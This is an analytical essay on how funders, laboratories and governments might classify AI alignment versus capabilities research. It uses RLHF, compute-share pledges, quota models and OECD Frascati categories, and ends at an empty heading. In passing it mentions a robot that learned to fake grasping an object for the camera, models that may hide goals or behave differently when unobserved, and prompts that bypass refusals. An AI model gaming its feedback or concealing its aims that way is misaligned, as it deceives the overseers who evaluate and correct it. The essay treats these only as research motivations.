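# How funders, laboratories and governments could classify alignment and capabilities research

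## What alignment and capabilities research are, and why sorting them is hard

Alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliably do what people intend, including when the systems are very capable. Capabilities research makes AI systems better at a wide range of tasks. Research funders, companies dividing staff and chips among projects, and AI regulators increasingly want to treat the two differently. They may want to fund one, limit the other, or require companies to disclose how much of each they do. To do any of this, they need a rule for classifying projects. Such a rule is hard to write because a single project often advances both alignment and capabilities, and nobody can be sure in advance which effect will be larger.

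### Four kinds of research

A team doing alignment research might test whether a model that behaves well under supervision still behaves well when it has reason to think nobody is watching. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sorts its own projects by type, and its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) defines capabilities research as work that makes systems "generally better at any sort of task", for instance by making large language models (systems that learn from huge quantities of text to produce text) more efficient.

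Safety research includes alignment research as well as work on misuse, robustness, testing and monitoring. Building software that detects people seeking a chatbot's help with a weapon is safety research but hardly alignment research, since the chatbot may be doing exactly what its user intends. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides safety research into four areas. Robustness helps systems withstand attackers and unusual situations, and monitoring detects hazards. Alignment, in this scheme, reduces hazards within the model itself, such as dishonesty or a tendency to seek power, while "systemic safety" deals with risks in the model's surroundings.

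*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors, draws the outer boundary differently. It covers only technical work on general-purpose systems that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". The word "merely" means that research that does both is included.

Applications research improves AI on one narrow task and is unlikely to carry over to others. For example, a new program might find tumours in breast scans slightly more accurately than the last one. Such work may be very valuable, but it does little to help build a system that can do everything or to make such a system trustworthy.

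### Words that first described machines

"Aligned" and "capable" began as descriptions of AI systems. A system is capable if it can do many things well, and aligned if it tries to do what people want from it. A system can have either quality without the other. For example, a very capable system could pursue the wrong goal. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, argues that the distinction is useful at the level of AI systems.

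Alignment and capabilities can overlap. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Alignment and capabilities* gives the example of a chess program. Its makers intend it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intend.

The word has since gained two more uses. Companies began to call their current products "aligned". Commenters on Ngo's post traced this to OpenAI's 2021 paper on Codex, a model that writes code, and its release of the InstructGPT models in January 2022, and recalled that people in the field complained at the time. "Alignment" also became the name of an activity. In their glossary, Casper and Mindermann define it as creating or modifying AI to meet intended behaviour, goals and values, and warn that other authors use definitions that are not equivalent.

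Ngo has three objections to classifying research as "alignment" to the extent that it can make AI systems more aligned, and as "capabilities" to the extent that it can make them more capable.

Sorting research by its effects requires predicting them, which Ngo thinks is very difficult. Important work tends to connect fields in ways that become clear only as it proceeds. Physicists' study of the motions of the stars led to laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin's study of barnacles and finches led to principles that cover all living things. A big advance in understanding neural networks, the trained mathematical structures inside modern AI, would probably have many uses too.

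Even if somebody knew the effects, researchers would still disagree about which of them are good, because they disagree about how AI is likely to go wrong. The harder a person thinks alignment is, the more existing work they will consider useless or harmful. Ngo cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as seeing most existing work this way, and Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, as defending research that pessimists reject.

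Ngo's remaining objection is that, from the standpoint of someone worried about very powerful AI, most machine-learning research is applications research, which is neither alignment nor capabilities research. So many companies do applications research that Ngo considers some published comparisons of the numbers of alignment and capabilities researchers very misleading.

People classifying research can partly address two of these problems. They can give applications research its own category, though someone must still judge what will carry over to other tasks. They can also reduce the guesswork about effects by testing finished models or waiting some years. But measurement can't settle disagreement about which effects are good, as the history of one training method shows.

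### The case of learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error to do whatever earns a numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that gives the reward, and a slightly wrong rule can produce behaviour nobody wanted. In June 2017 OpenAI and Google's AI laboratory DeepMind published a way around this problem. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) presented it as a step towards safe AI and as representative of its safety team's work. DeepMind (2017) described it as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety.

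The method, now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), runs in a loop. The system acts, at first at random. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second program estimates the reward that would best explain the person's choices so far, and the system trains to earn that estimated reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, write the link between rewards and choices as a probability. If R₁ and R₂ are the estimated rewards summed over each clip, then

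P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The program adjusts its estimate until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Nothing in the formula refers to safety, so the same procedure will teach whatever the raters prefer, whether that is honesty, obedience or a better backflip.

The showpiece was the backflip, which a simulated robot learned from about 900 human choices that took a person less than an hour. OpenAI also spent two hours writing a reward rule by hand and got a less elegant backflip. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that training on 700 human choices nearly matched training on the true reward, and that 1,400 choices from a simulated judge did slightly better than it. The method also had a flaw that safety researchers still worry about. One robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold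 its gripper between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping it.

It is hard to say whether this was alignment research, because the paper's introduction gives two reasons for the work. One is concern about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and the other is that solving the problem "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly". The idea was older than the paper, which cites a long line of work on learning from human ratings and rankings, going back to at least 2011.

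The method reached customers through language models. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF, as the first application of the company's alignment research to its product. Human raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. InstructGPT also made up facts less often and produced slightly less toxic text. The same training therefore improved the product and, on several measures, its safety, though OpenAI noted that a model that follows instructions better may also follow harmful ones better.

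OpenAI's explanation was that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. Whether unlocking an ability counts as a capabilities gain depends on the definition. It clearly counts for customers, who could not easily use the ability before. OpenAI released ChatGPT later in 2022, after training it with the same methods on conversations (OpenAI 2022).

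*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), published two months after ChatGPT's release, defends the decision to develop RLHF. It argues that difficult alignment problems are hard to work on before anyone has put basic solutions into practice, and that it is hard to know how RLHF fails without building it. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, use the same technical components. Christiano also thought the downside was small, because other training methods worked nearly as well for the products of the day, other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and slowing progress now could make it more abrupt later. In a footnote added long afterwards, Christiano guessed "wildly" that this involvement in RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

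Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in a reply to the post. He argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. Christiano answered that the underlying model had improved since GPT-3, that the chat format and easy public access explained most of ChatGPT's success, and that training on examples of good conversations would have had a very similar effect to RLHF.

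Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing once they compared figures. Habryka put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200–500 billion, and Christiano was then probably willing to accept that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to it. They still disagreed about how long withholding ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI. Christiano estimated one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both estimates are guesses, and they concern the release of ChatGPT, which RLHF only partly caused.

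The disagreement depended mainly on whether another method would have achieved what RLHF did. Some evidence came shortly afterwards, when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that became known as Sydney and behaved erratically. A later commenter in the same thread argued that Sydney had been trained with the next best method and was commercially unviable as a result. If so, RLHF had mattered a great deal. This counts against Christiano's view that substitutes worked nearly as well, but it relies on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the model, and it leaves open how soon somebody else would have built RLHF.

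Both sides accepted that the people who developed RLHF had safety motives. They disagreed about what would have happened if those people had not developed it, which no project description or test score can show. Anthropic, which several former OpenAI researchers founded, took Christiano's side and wrote that RLHF was safety research, largely because later safety techniques could not have existed without it. Christiano was more cautious in one respect. He held that RLHF work does not automatically count as alignment work, and that each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure.

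### Other cases of spillover

Spillover is a gain in general capabilities that comes out of work done for safety, or the reverse. RLHF is the best documented case, but Ngo lists several others, some of them still predictions:

- **AI critics** are models that look for mistakes in the output of other models, so that people can supervise work they could not check alone. In one experiment that Ngo cites, critics found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human reviewers had rated flawless. Cleaner training data makes for a stronger model.
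- **Interpretability** is the study of what goes on inside a model. It may reveal a hidden goal, and it also lets engineers adjust a model's internal activity to get more capable behaviour.
- **Eliciting latent knowledge** means getting a model to report what it has learned but does not express. The aim is to catch a model that conceals something. The same technique might extract what DeepMind's AlphaFold has implicitly learned about how proteins fold.

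MIRI took the possibility seriously enough to keep some of its theoretical work on agents secret, for fear that it would advance capabilities.

Arguments about such cases easily turn personal. TW123, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one camp that accuses AI companies of doing capabilities work under the name of alignment and another that thinks good alignment research is impossible without capability gains. TW123 thinks people often want to know whether somebody is a good person for doing the research. A classification scheme cannot answer that question, and its designers would do well to avoid suggesting that it can.

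### Four bases for a label

A label can rest on four different kinds of fact about a project. RLHF comes out differently depending on which one a classifier uses.

**Declared purpose** is what the researchers or their funder say the work is for. The 2017 project was safety research by this criterion, though it also had a second purpose. A commenter on Ngo's post defended defining alignment research as research done primarily to make AI aligned. Ngo replied that this definition would include a team that trains a new leading model in order to study it, and that someone could read all the work of Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, without learning whether it qualified. The commenter thought motives were easier to judge than effects, since people usually state them, but agreed that grantmakers should look at whether a proposal is useful.

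**Method** is the topic researchers study and the techniques they use. Ngo's alternative, a grid of research types, classifies research this way. A reader can check the method from the paper alone, but training on human preferences is the same method whether the raters reward honesty or salesmanship.

**Measured effect** is how much the work changes a model's safety and capability scores. Hendrycks and Mazeika favour something close to this when they ask researchers to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. It is also the natural way to check for safetywashing, which is presenting an advance in capabilities as progress in safety. InstructGPT improved on both safety and capabilities, so its classification would depend on which tests were chosen and how much each one counted.

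**Later consequences** are what the research contributed to, traced years afterwards. For RLHF, they include ChatGPT, the investment that followed it, and later safety techniques that Anthropic credits to RLHF. This basis comes closest to what most people care about, but a funder who must decide this month can't use it.

### Six projects to sort

An invented portfolio makes it possible to compare the bases on the same material. It has six projects and costs 100 units in all.

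| | Project | Cost | Why the label is open to argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Preference training that makes a chatbot follow instructions | 30 | The chatbot becomes more obedient and more useful at once |
| B | Finding the internal circuits of a language model | 10 | Knowledge of the circuits can serve inspection or better performance |
| C | AI critics that help people find errors in code | 20 | The critics can also clean the training data of stronger coding models |
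| D | Defences against prompts that bypass refusals | 10 | The work counters misuse, which is a safety problem but perhaps not an alignment problem |
| E | Practice environments for long software tasks | 25 | Skill at software may or may not carry over to other work |
| F | Theory of why large networks generalise, that is, why they cope with cases they never saw in training | 5 | The theory has no particular use in view and could help either side |

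Project A is similar to the InstructGPT work, and project C is similar to the critics in Ngo's list. Together they account for half the money. If one funder called both alignment research and another called both capabilities research, their reported alignment shares for the same portfolio would differ by 50 percentage points, even if they agreed about every other project.

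## Deciding what the label will be used for and what will be counted

If two funders report alignment shares 50 percentage points apart for the same portfolio, whether they need to resolve the difference depends on what they will use the label for. A misclassification that hardly matters in a yearly total can end a research project if a regulator makes it. People designing a classification should therefore decide its purpose first, and then whether to count grants, papers, staff, money or chip-hours.

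### Four uses of the label

Publishing statistics is the mildest use of the label, because no project directly gains or loses anything and mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel. Even a definition that always errs in the same direction can show a trend, as long as it stays the same. The harm comes when a total is badly wrong and people base policy on it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are on safety, and argue from it that research must change direction. Their argument would still hold if the true figure were 5%, but it would fail at 40%.

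A funder who mistakes a safety project for capabilities research may stop it from going ahead if nobody else will pay for it. The opposite mistake spends safety money on capabilities research. How bad that is depends partly on whether somebody else would have done the work anyway, which Christiano and Habryka disagreed about in the case of RLHF. Grantmakers can at least read the whole proposal, question the applicants and refuse to renew a grant that went wrong.

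A quota or pledge obliges a company to devote a share of its resources to safety. If the rule counts a capabilities project as safety, that project fills part of the quota, and the company can do less safety work than it promised. If the rule leaves out real safety projects, the company gets no credit for them and may drop them in favour of projects that count. Counting capabilities work as safety is the more likely mistake, because the company usually describes its own projects.

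The remaining use of the label is to restrict capabilities research or exempt safety research from a restriction. Wrongly restricting a safety project may stop it, while missing a large capabilities project defeats the purpose of the rule. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the compute that AI companies spend on capabilities. They write that "False-positives are better than false-negatives", meaning that they would rather restrict some harmless work than let through work that speeds up AI. They note that calling everything a company does "capabilities" would be simple and hard to cheat. But they also see a drawback in restricting the wrong work, and they prefer a narrower definition partly because it lets companies use the remaining compute for safety.

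### How sure a classifier needs to be

These differences lead to a simple rule. Suppose that every project is either safety or capabilities research, and let p be the probability that a project is capabilities research. Let f be the harm from mislabelling safety research as capabilities, and m the harm from mislabelling capabilities research as safety.

Calling the project capabilities research is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)f. Calling it safety research is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of pm. The capabilities label is the cheaper choice when

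(1 − p)f < pm, which is the same as p > f / (f + m)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and the classifier picks the more likely label. If missing capabilities work is nine times as bad as the reverse mistake, the threshold falls to 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, and a project with only a 15% chance of being capabilities research gets that label. A grantmaker might instead consider rejecting good safety work three times as bad as accidentally funding capabilities work, which would raise the threshold to 0.75.

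The invented portfolio shows how much this matters. The probabilities in the table are invented too, and all three classifiers accept them.

| Project | Cost | p | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Preference training | 30 | 0.6 | safety | capabilities | capabilities |
| B Internal circuits | 10 | 0.2 | safety | safety | capabilities |
| C AI critics | 20 | 0.4 | safety | safety | capabilities |
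| D Defences against bypassing refusals | 10 | 0.05 | safety | safety | safety |
| E Practice environments for software | 25 | 0.8 | capabilities | capabilities | capabilities |
| F Theory of generalisation | 5 | 0.3 | safety | safety | capabilities |
| **Capabilities total** | | | **25** | **55** | **90** |

The three classifiers agree about every fact and still report totals of 25, 55 and 90. The best figure for a statistician is 50, which comes from multiplying each cost by its probability and adding up the results. A cautious regulator's labels may work well for regulation, but reusing them as statistics would overstate capabilities spending by 40 units.

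The rule needs only the ratio of m to f, which people can debate openly without assigning a value to either mistake. Estimating p is harder because it depends on which basis the classifier uses, and often on evidence from people who want a particular answer.

### What to count

Grants and projects are easy to count because funders already keep lists of them, but a simple count doesn't account for their size. Projects A and C are a third of the portfolio by number but half by cost.

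Outsiders can count a company's papers without its permission, but only the papers it chooses to release. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares companies by the volume of their publications. Its author was most surprised by a marked fall in Anthropic's safety share, but allows that the real share may not have changed, because the part of the company responsible for capabilities may have become more vocal. Secrecy can also inflate a company's safety share, if the company publishes its safety work but keeps its best training methods to itself.

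Headcount measures human effort, including work that needs little compute, so it can give a very different picture from a measure of compute. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that this share does not directly show the total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). If, hypothetically, a fifth of Anthropic's researchers worked on safety, the safety share would be 20% by headcount but 6% by compute, and the average safety researcher would be using about a quarter as much compute as a colleague on other research.

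Headcount is also becoming less informative as AI systems do more of the research, because it includes the people directing AI agents but not the agents. IT之家 reported Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

Money would be a good common unit because it covers both salaries and chips, but company accounts are often not detailed enough. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, sorts companies' spending into research compute, other compute, staffing and everything else, but it could not separate out Anthropic's staffing costs.

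Chip-hours measure a resource that large AI companies are short of, and computers can log them automatically. But chip-hours miss most of the work in a project like F, which mainly takes thought. Unless they are weighted, they also count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one, which does more work. Somebody still has to label each job. The economist Li Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that Anthropic's 6% relies on best-effort labels for a single week. Dean and Larsen propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) audited disclosures in which companies log the chip-hours of every job.

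Every percentage also needs a stated denominator. Gan considers a company that gives 50% of its compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety gets 5% of all the compute but 9% of the research compute. If a pledge doesn't specify the denominator, the company can nearly double the percentage it reports without changing how it allocates compute.

### Pledges and quotas for safety

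OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members.

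In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous*, Kahn (2024) reported that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to about six people familiar with its work. Executives repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. One source said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, but Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Tech Brew later relayed New Yorker reporting that the team got around 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

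OpenAI answered that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company and that the company was still keeping it. That reading is hard to reconcile with an announcement about a new team, but the wording allowed it. A company that counts all its safety work can include testing and monitoring it would have done anyway.

The phrase "secured to date" also tied the pledge to a fixed amount of compute. If OpenAI's compute doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total three years later. So the company could have kept its promise in full while the share of its compute going to safety shrank.

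Bengio and colleagues proposed a larger share and a different unit. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use, which they describe as comparable to capabilities funding. A third can match capabilities funding only if a good part of the budget goes to something else, which would be applications research.

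Their long list of what counts includes honesty, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. A funder who wanted a third of the budget for alignment research alone would be setting a much stricter target. In the invented portfolio, projects B and D together make up only 20% of spending. Adding the AI critics of project C brings the total to 40%, so whether the funder meets the target depends on one disputed label.

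The proposals of 2026 mostly count compute. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested setting minimum shares of compute for certain uses. The US government could require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. The group doubts that regulators could separate safety research from capabilities research, since companies know far more than regulators do and most projects are probably a mixture. It therefore proposes requiring companies to publish the results of the work they count as safety research, along with most of the code. A company that counted capabilities research as safety research would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors.

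The group would also begin with a safety minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies spent all of it on capabilities. In the error rule, this lowers m while the regulator learns. However, the AI Futures Project concedes that publication may lead companies to keep their most advanced code out of the safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the research less relevant.

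*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, by the LessWrong user ptd (2026), would tie the quota to how capable AI has become. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives a model a single score for general ability, and ptd puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd estimates that safety often takes 20–30% of a plant's capital costs. The comparison is loose, because those costs pay for protecting a particular plant, not for research. But ptd defends 25% as a figure companies might actually agree to, and does not consider it enough.

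The numbers are hard to compare because they are shares of different totals. A third of the research budget is about 18% of all compute, if compute is split as Gan initially assumes and spending is proportional to compute. The AI Futures Project's 25% of all compute would be 45% of research compute at that split. Under the group's own plan, it would be 83% of research compute, because customers would get so much of the remaining compute.

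None of these quotas is binding yet. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Gan points out that the accord sets no amount of compute for safety research. Anthropic does publish some figures. The allocation of compute is one of three measurements in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to have outside evaluators monitor the measurements.

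### Why spillover matters so much for a quota

Anyone who sets a quota now does so before knowing how well safety research works. Gan built a model to find out how much is lost by not knowing this. The model covers one company during a dangerous period that begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. The period lasts 18 months if the company goes at full speed.

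The company divides its compute K into a share x for capabilities research, s for safety research and i for customers, so that x + s + i = 1. Its AI's capability, F, grows at the rate

φ(F) × (xK)^½

where φ(F) is larger for more capable AI, because better AI speeds up research. The square root means that halving the capabilities share slows progress by about 29%, not by half. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge S, and the risk of catastrophe at each later moment shrinks by the factor e^(−S). Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

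Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The figure comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan does not present it as an estimate. A regulator tries to lower this probability by fixing the three shares in advance. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and no milestone may be delayed by more than 12 months.

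The regulator doesn't know which of 13 versions of safety research is correct. In ten of them, safety work does not advance capabilities, though it may be much less productive than expected or lose its value as AI improves. In these ten, the fixed choice leaves the probability of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than the best fixed shares would have if the regulator had known the correct version. In the other three, an hour of safety compute advances capabilities as much as a fifth of an hour of capabilities compute. The gap then reaches 5.90 points in the main case, if customers can use all the compute that capabilities research frees when it ends.

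Dangerous AI arriving sooner accounts for little of the gap. With the shares Gan's regulator chooses, the probability of catastrophe is 58.1% in the basic version and 58.7% with spillover added. Most of the gap arises because spillover reduces what customers give up for safety research. The company finishes sooner, so customers get the freed compute sooner. The same sacrifice by customers could have supported more safety research, so the regulator has set the safety share too low. Without spillover, the same shares take the same amount from customers however well safety research works, so the regulator has little to regret.

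Knowing in advance whether there is spillover would cut the largest gap from 5.90 points to zero, while knowing whether safety research is unproductive would not change it. When Gan varied the assumptions in 12 ways, the gap was still much smaller without spillover (at most 1.13 points) than with it (7.2 to 10.7 points). But the model assumes that information about spillover is free and perfect, and it also assumes the rate of one fifth. A small gap doesn't mean a safe outcome either, since the basic version still has a 58% chance of catastrophe.

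Someone designing a quota therefore needs to know how much safety projects advance capabilities, as well as which projects are safety research. This spillover matters more as limits on capabilities research tighten. Gan and the AI Futures Project both assume that compute spent on safety advances capabilities a fifth as much as the same compute spent on capabilities directly. In Gan's main case, capabilities research keeps 50% of compute and safety gets 14.5%, so spillover is equivalent to adding about 3 points to the 50. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, capabilities research gets 5% and safety gets 25%, so spillover is equivalent to adding another 5 points to the 5. Half of the effective capabilities effort would then come from work that the regulator had correctly labelled as safety research.

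## How official research statistics sort research, and the dispute over basic and applied

Since the 1960s, government statisticians have been classifying research that has more than one purpose. In June 1963 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, met national experts in Frascati, Italy, to agree on how to survey spending on research and experimental development (R&D). Their agreement became the Frascati Manual, now in its seventh edition, *Frascati Manual 2015*. Countries outside the OECD also follow it, and the international rules for national accounts have used its definitions to count R&D spending as investment since a 2008 revision.

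People designing a classification of AI research can learn from the manual's procedure and from the long dispute over its best-known categories, basic and applied research.

### Five tests for research

A statistician first decides whether an activity is R&D at all. Under the OECD's rules, it must pass all five of these tests:

- It is novel. The work aims at new findings, which in a company means findings that are new to the business and not already in use in its industry. Copying a competitor's product does not count.
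- It is creative. The work pursues original ideas and goes beyond routine changes.
- Its outcome is uncertain. At the start, nobody can say exactly what the result will be or how much time and money it will take.
- It is systematic. Somebody plans it, budgets for it and keeps records.
- Its results are transferable or reproducible. A company may keep them secret, but it must record them so that its other researchers can use them. Failed experiments count too.

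Routine blood tests at a medical check-up do not meet these criteria, for example, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug does.

AI companies do both routine testing and R&D. Running the usual safety tests on each new model is routine, like a standard blood test, but inventing a test that could detect a model hiding its goals would be R&D. A company's safety budget may therefore include much work that a statistician would not count as research.

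### Three types of R&D

Work that passes the tests falls into one of three types. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work done "primarily to acquire new knowledge" about the foundations of phenomena, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research also seeks new knowledge but is "directed primarily towards a specific, practical aim or objective". Experimental development uses existing knowledge to make new products or processes or improve old ones, while producing additional knowledge.

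One of the OECD's examples shows how work on polymers can fall into each of the three categories. Studying how a class of chemical reactions makes polymers under various conditions is basic research. Trying to optimise one of these reactions to produce a polymer with particular properties is applied research. Scaling up the optimised process and exploring what to make from the polymer is experimental development.

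The main criterion is how people expect to use the results. Statisticians can also ask how soon the project is likely to produce usable results and how many fields might use them. The more fundamental the research, the wider its range of possible uses.

Researchers are often both curious and trying to be useful. The word "primarily" lets statisticians classify such projects by their main aim, so that each unit of money goes into only one category and the categories add up to the national total. But the figures leave out the lesser aim. If a funder supports ten projects, each motivated 60% by curiosity and 40% by a practical problem, it would report 100% basic research. The OECD doesn't say how large an aim has to be to count as primary, and researchers could hardly put a percentage on their motives even if it did.

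The OECD accepts that some projects "genuinely straddle categories", such as the search for a treatment during an epidemic, which may involve both basic and applied research. The OECD recommends judging each project by its expected results, and it allows statisticians to split a project into parts. It also divides basic research into "pure" research, which seeks knowledge for its own sake, and "oriented" research, which is meant to provide a broad base of knowledge for solving present or future problems.

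### Separate codes for field and objective

The type of R&D doesn't indicate the subject, so statisticians record the subject separately. The manual lists 42 fields in six groups, from mathematics to the arts. Two projects belong to the same field if their content is similar enough, as judged by the knowledge they draw on, what they study, their methods and their areas of application. Most AI research would go under "computer and information sciences".

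When statisticians analyse government research budgets, they also classify the spending by its objective. The OECD recommends a European list of 14 objectives, including health, energy, defence, and industrial production and technology. Two of the 14 are categories for the general advancement of knowledge, which cover research without a more specific objective. One of these is for research that universities pay for out of their general government grants.

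The objective of research can differ from what its field suggests. If a defence ministry funds research on fuel cells to power remote military posts, the content is energy-related engineering, but the primary objective is defence. The funder alone doesn't determine the objective, so health research that a defence ministry funds for civil purposes still belongs under health.

A government might pay for a new aircraft mainly for military reasons, but also to encourage exports and help civil aviation. In reports to international organisations, the whole project counts as defence. Countries may also record a secondary objective, but the OECD warns that people comparing objectives may then fail to account for the overlap.

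Funders and researchers can also disagree about a project's objective, or about how much research it contains. In one of the OECD's examples, a government gives universities a grant of 100, of which it allocates 30 on the basis of research excellence. If the universities spend 40 on research one year and 20 the next, a survey of them will show those amounts, while the government's budget figures will show 30 in both years. Both sets of figures are correct, because the survey measures what the universities spent on research and the budget measures what the government intended for it.

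### Three AI projects under the Frascati rules

Three projects from the invented portfolio show what these codes can and cannot record.

| Project | Cost | Type of R&D | Field | Objective, if a government pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B Internal circuits | 10 | Basic or applied, depending on the team's main aim | Computer and information sciences | General advancement of knowledge, or industrial production and technology |
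| E Practice environments for software | 25 | Experimental development, apart from any routine work | Computer and information sciences | Industrial production and technology |
| F Theory of generalisation | 5 | Basic | Computer and information sciences, or mathematics | General advancement of knowledge |

Project F is the easiest to classify. The team has no particular use in view, so its work is basic research, even though the theory might later help either safety or capabilities.

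How Project B is classified depends on the team's purpose. It is pure basic research if the team is mapping a model's circuits just to understand them, oriented basic research if the team expects the knowledge to help people deal with hidden goals in future models, and applied research if the team is building a tool to inspect a particular model. Of the 40 units spent on the three projects, basic research makes up 37.5% if B is basic and 12.5% if it is applied.

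Project E is experimental development, because it uses existing knowledge to improve a product. But if the team writes more practice environments by following an established procedure, that part of the work fails the tests of novelty and creativity. R&D statistics then exclude it, even though it may still make the model more capable.

None of the codes separates safety from capabilities. Project D, which builds defences against prompts that bypass refusals, would probably be coded the same way as project E, as experimental development in computer science for industrial technology, even though the earlier calculation gave D a 5% chance of being capabilities research and E an 80% chance. The same limitation appears in the OECD's computing examples, where the OECD classifies a study of spammers' business model and motives, meant to reduce spam, as applied research. A study of how to get more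 spam past the filters would also be applied research in computer science.

### What the guidance of 2025 changed

The OECD has since addressed AI more directly. In February 2025 it released a draft annex to the manual, *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), with advice on machine-learning projects. It issued the final guidance on June 30, 2025, as a complement to the 2015 edition. According to OECD summaries, the final guidance also covers machine learning.

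The OECD draft goes through a machine-learning project stage by stage. Preparing data counts as R&D only when it is an integral and exclusive part of an R&D project. Designing and training a model will "in most cases be at best an element of experimental development", unless a separate project studies the model's features. Project B fits this exception fairly well. Evaluating a finished model may count as R&D, depending on what uncertainty the evaluation resolves. Monitoring and maintaining a model after release will usually not count, though developing a new automatic monitoring system could count as a project of its own.

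The draft does not separate safety from capabilities, and it could make safety work harder to see. Testing and monitoring are a large part of safety work and among the activities most likely to fall outside R&D. The draft cites UK tax authority guidance that testing counts as R&D if the results feed back into development, but not if it only confirms that a product works. On that reading, useful safety work may not count as R&D, for example when a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before release, finds none and releases it.

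According to the draft, machine-learning development may become so automatic that it counts as routine and is no longer R&D. The OECD's manual also treats human input as inherent to creativity and requires a researcher to contribute to every R&D project. Anthropic's use of Claude to lead part of its research meets this rule as long as people supervise the work, but a project run entirely by AI agents would not, however original its results.

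Companies may also refuse to make the distinctions that statisticians need. According to the OECD draft, Amazon told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that any line between its R&D and related work would be "imprecise and inconsistent" with its approach to innovation. Yet Amazon's accounts report R&D tax credits, which suggests that it can separate R&D from other work when it has a financial reason to. An AI company could make the same argument against separating safety research from capabilities research.

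Other recent work does not fill this gap. Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence*, developed a way to estimate how much countries invest in AI. Its four groups, as summarised by the Western Balkans Info Hub, are skills, R&D, data and equipment, and other intellectual property, with none for safety research. Aristodemou, Appelt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the relevance of R&D funding towards societal goals*, trained a program to code projects by their relevance to the United Nations' development goals, not to AI safety. The OECD still presents the 2015 edition of its manual as current, and an OECD paper on business surveys mentions only a "potential future revision".

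### The linear model of innovation

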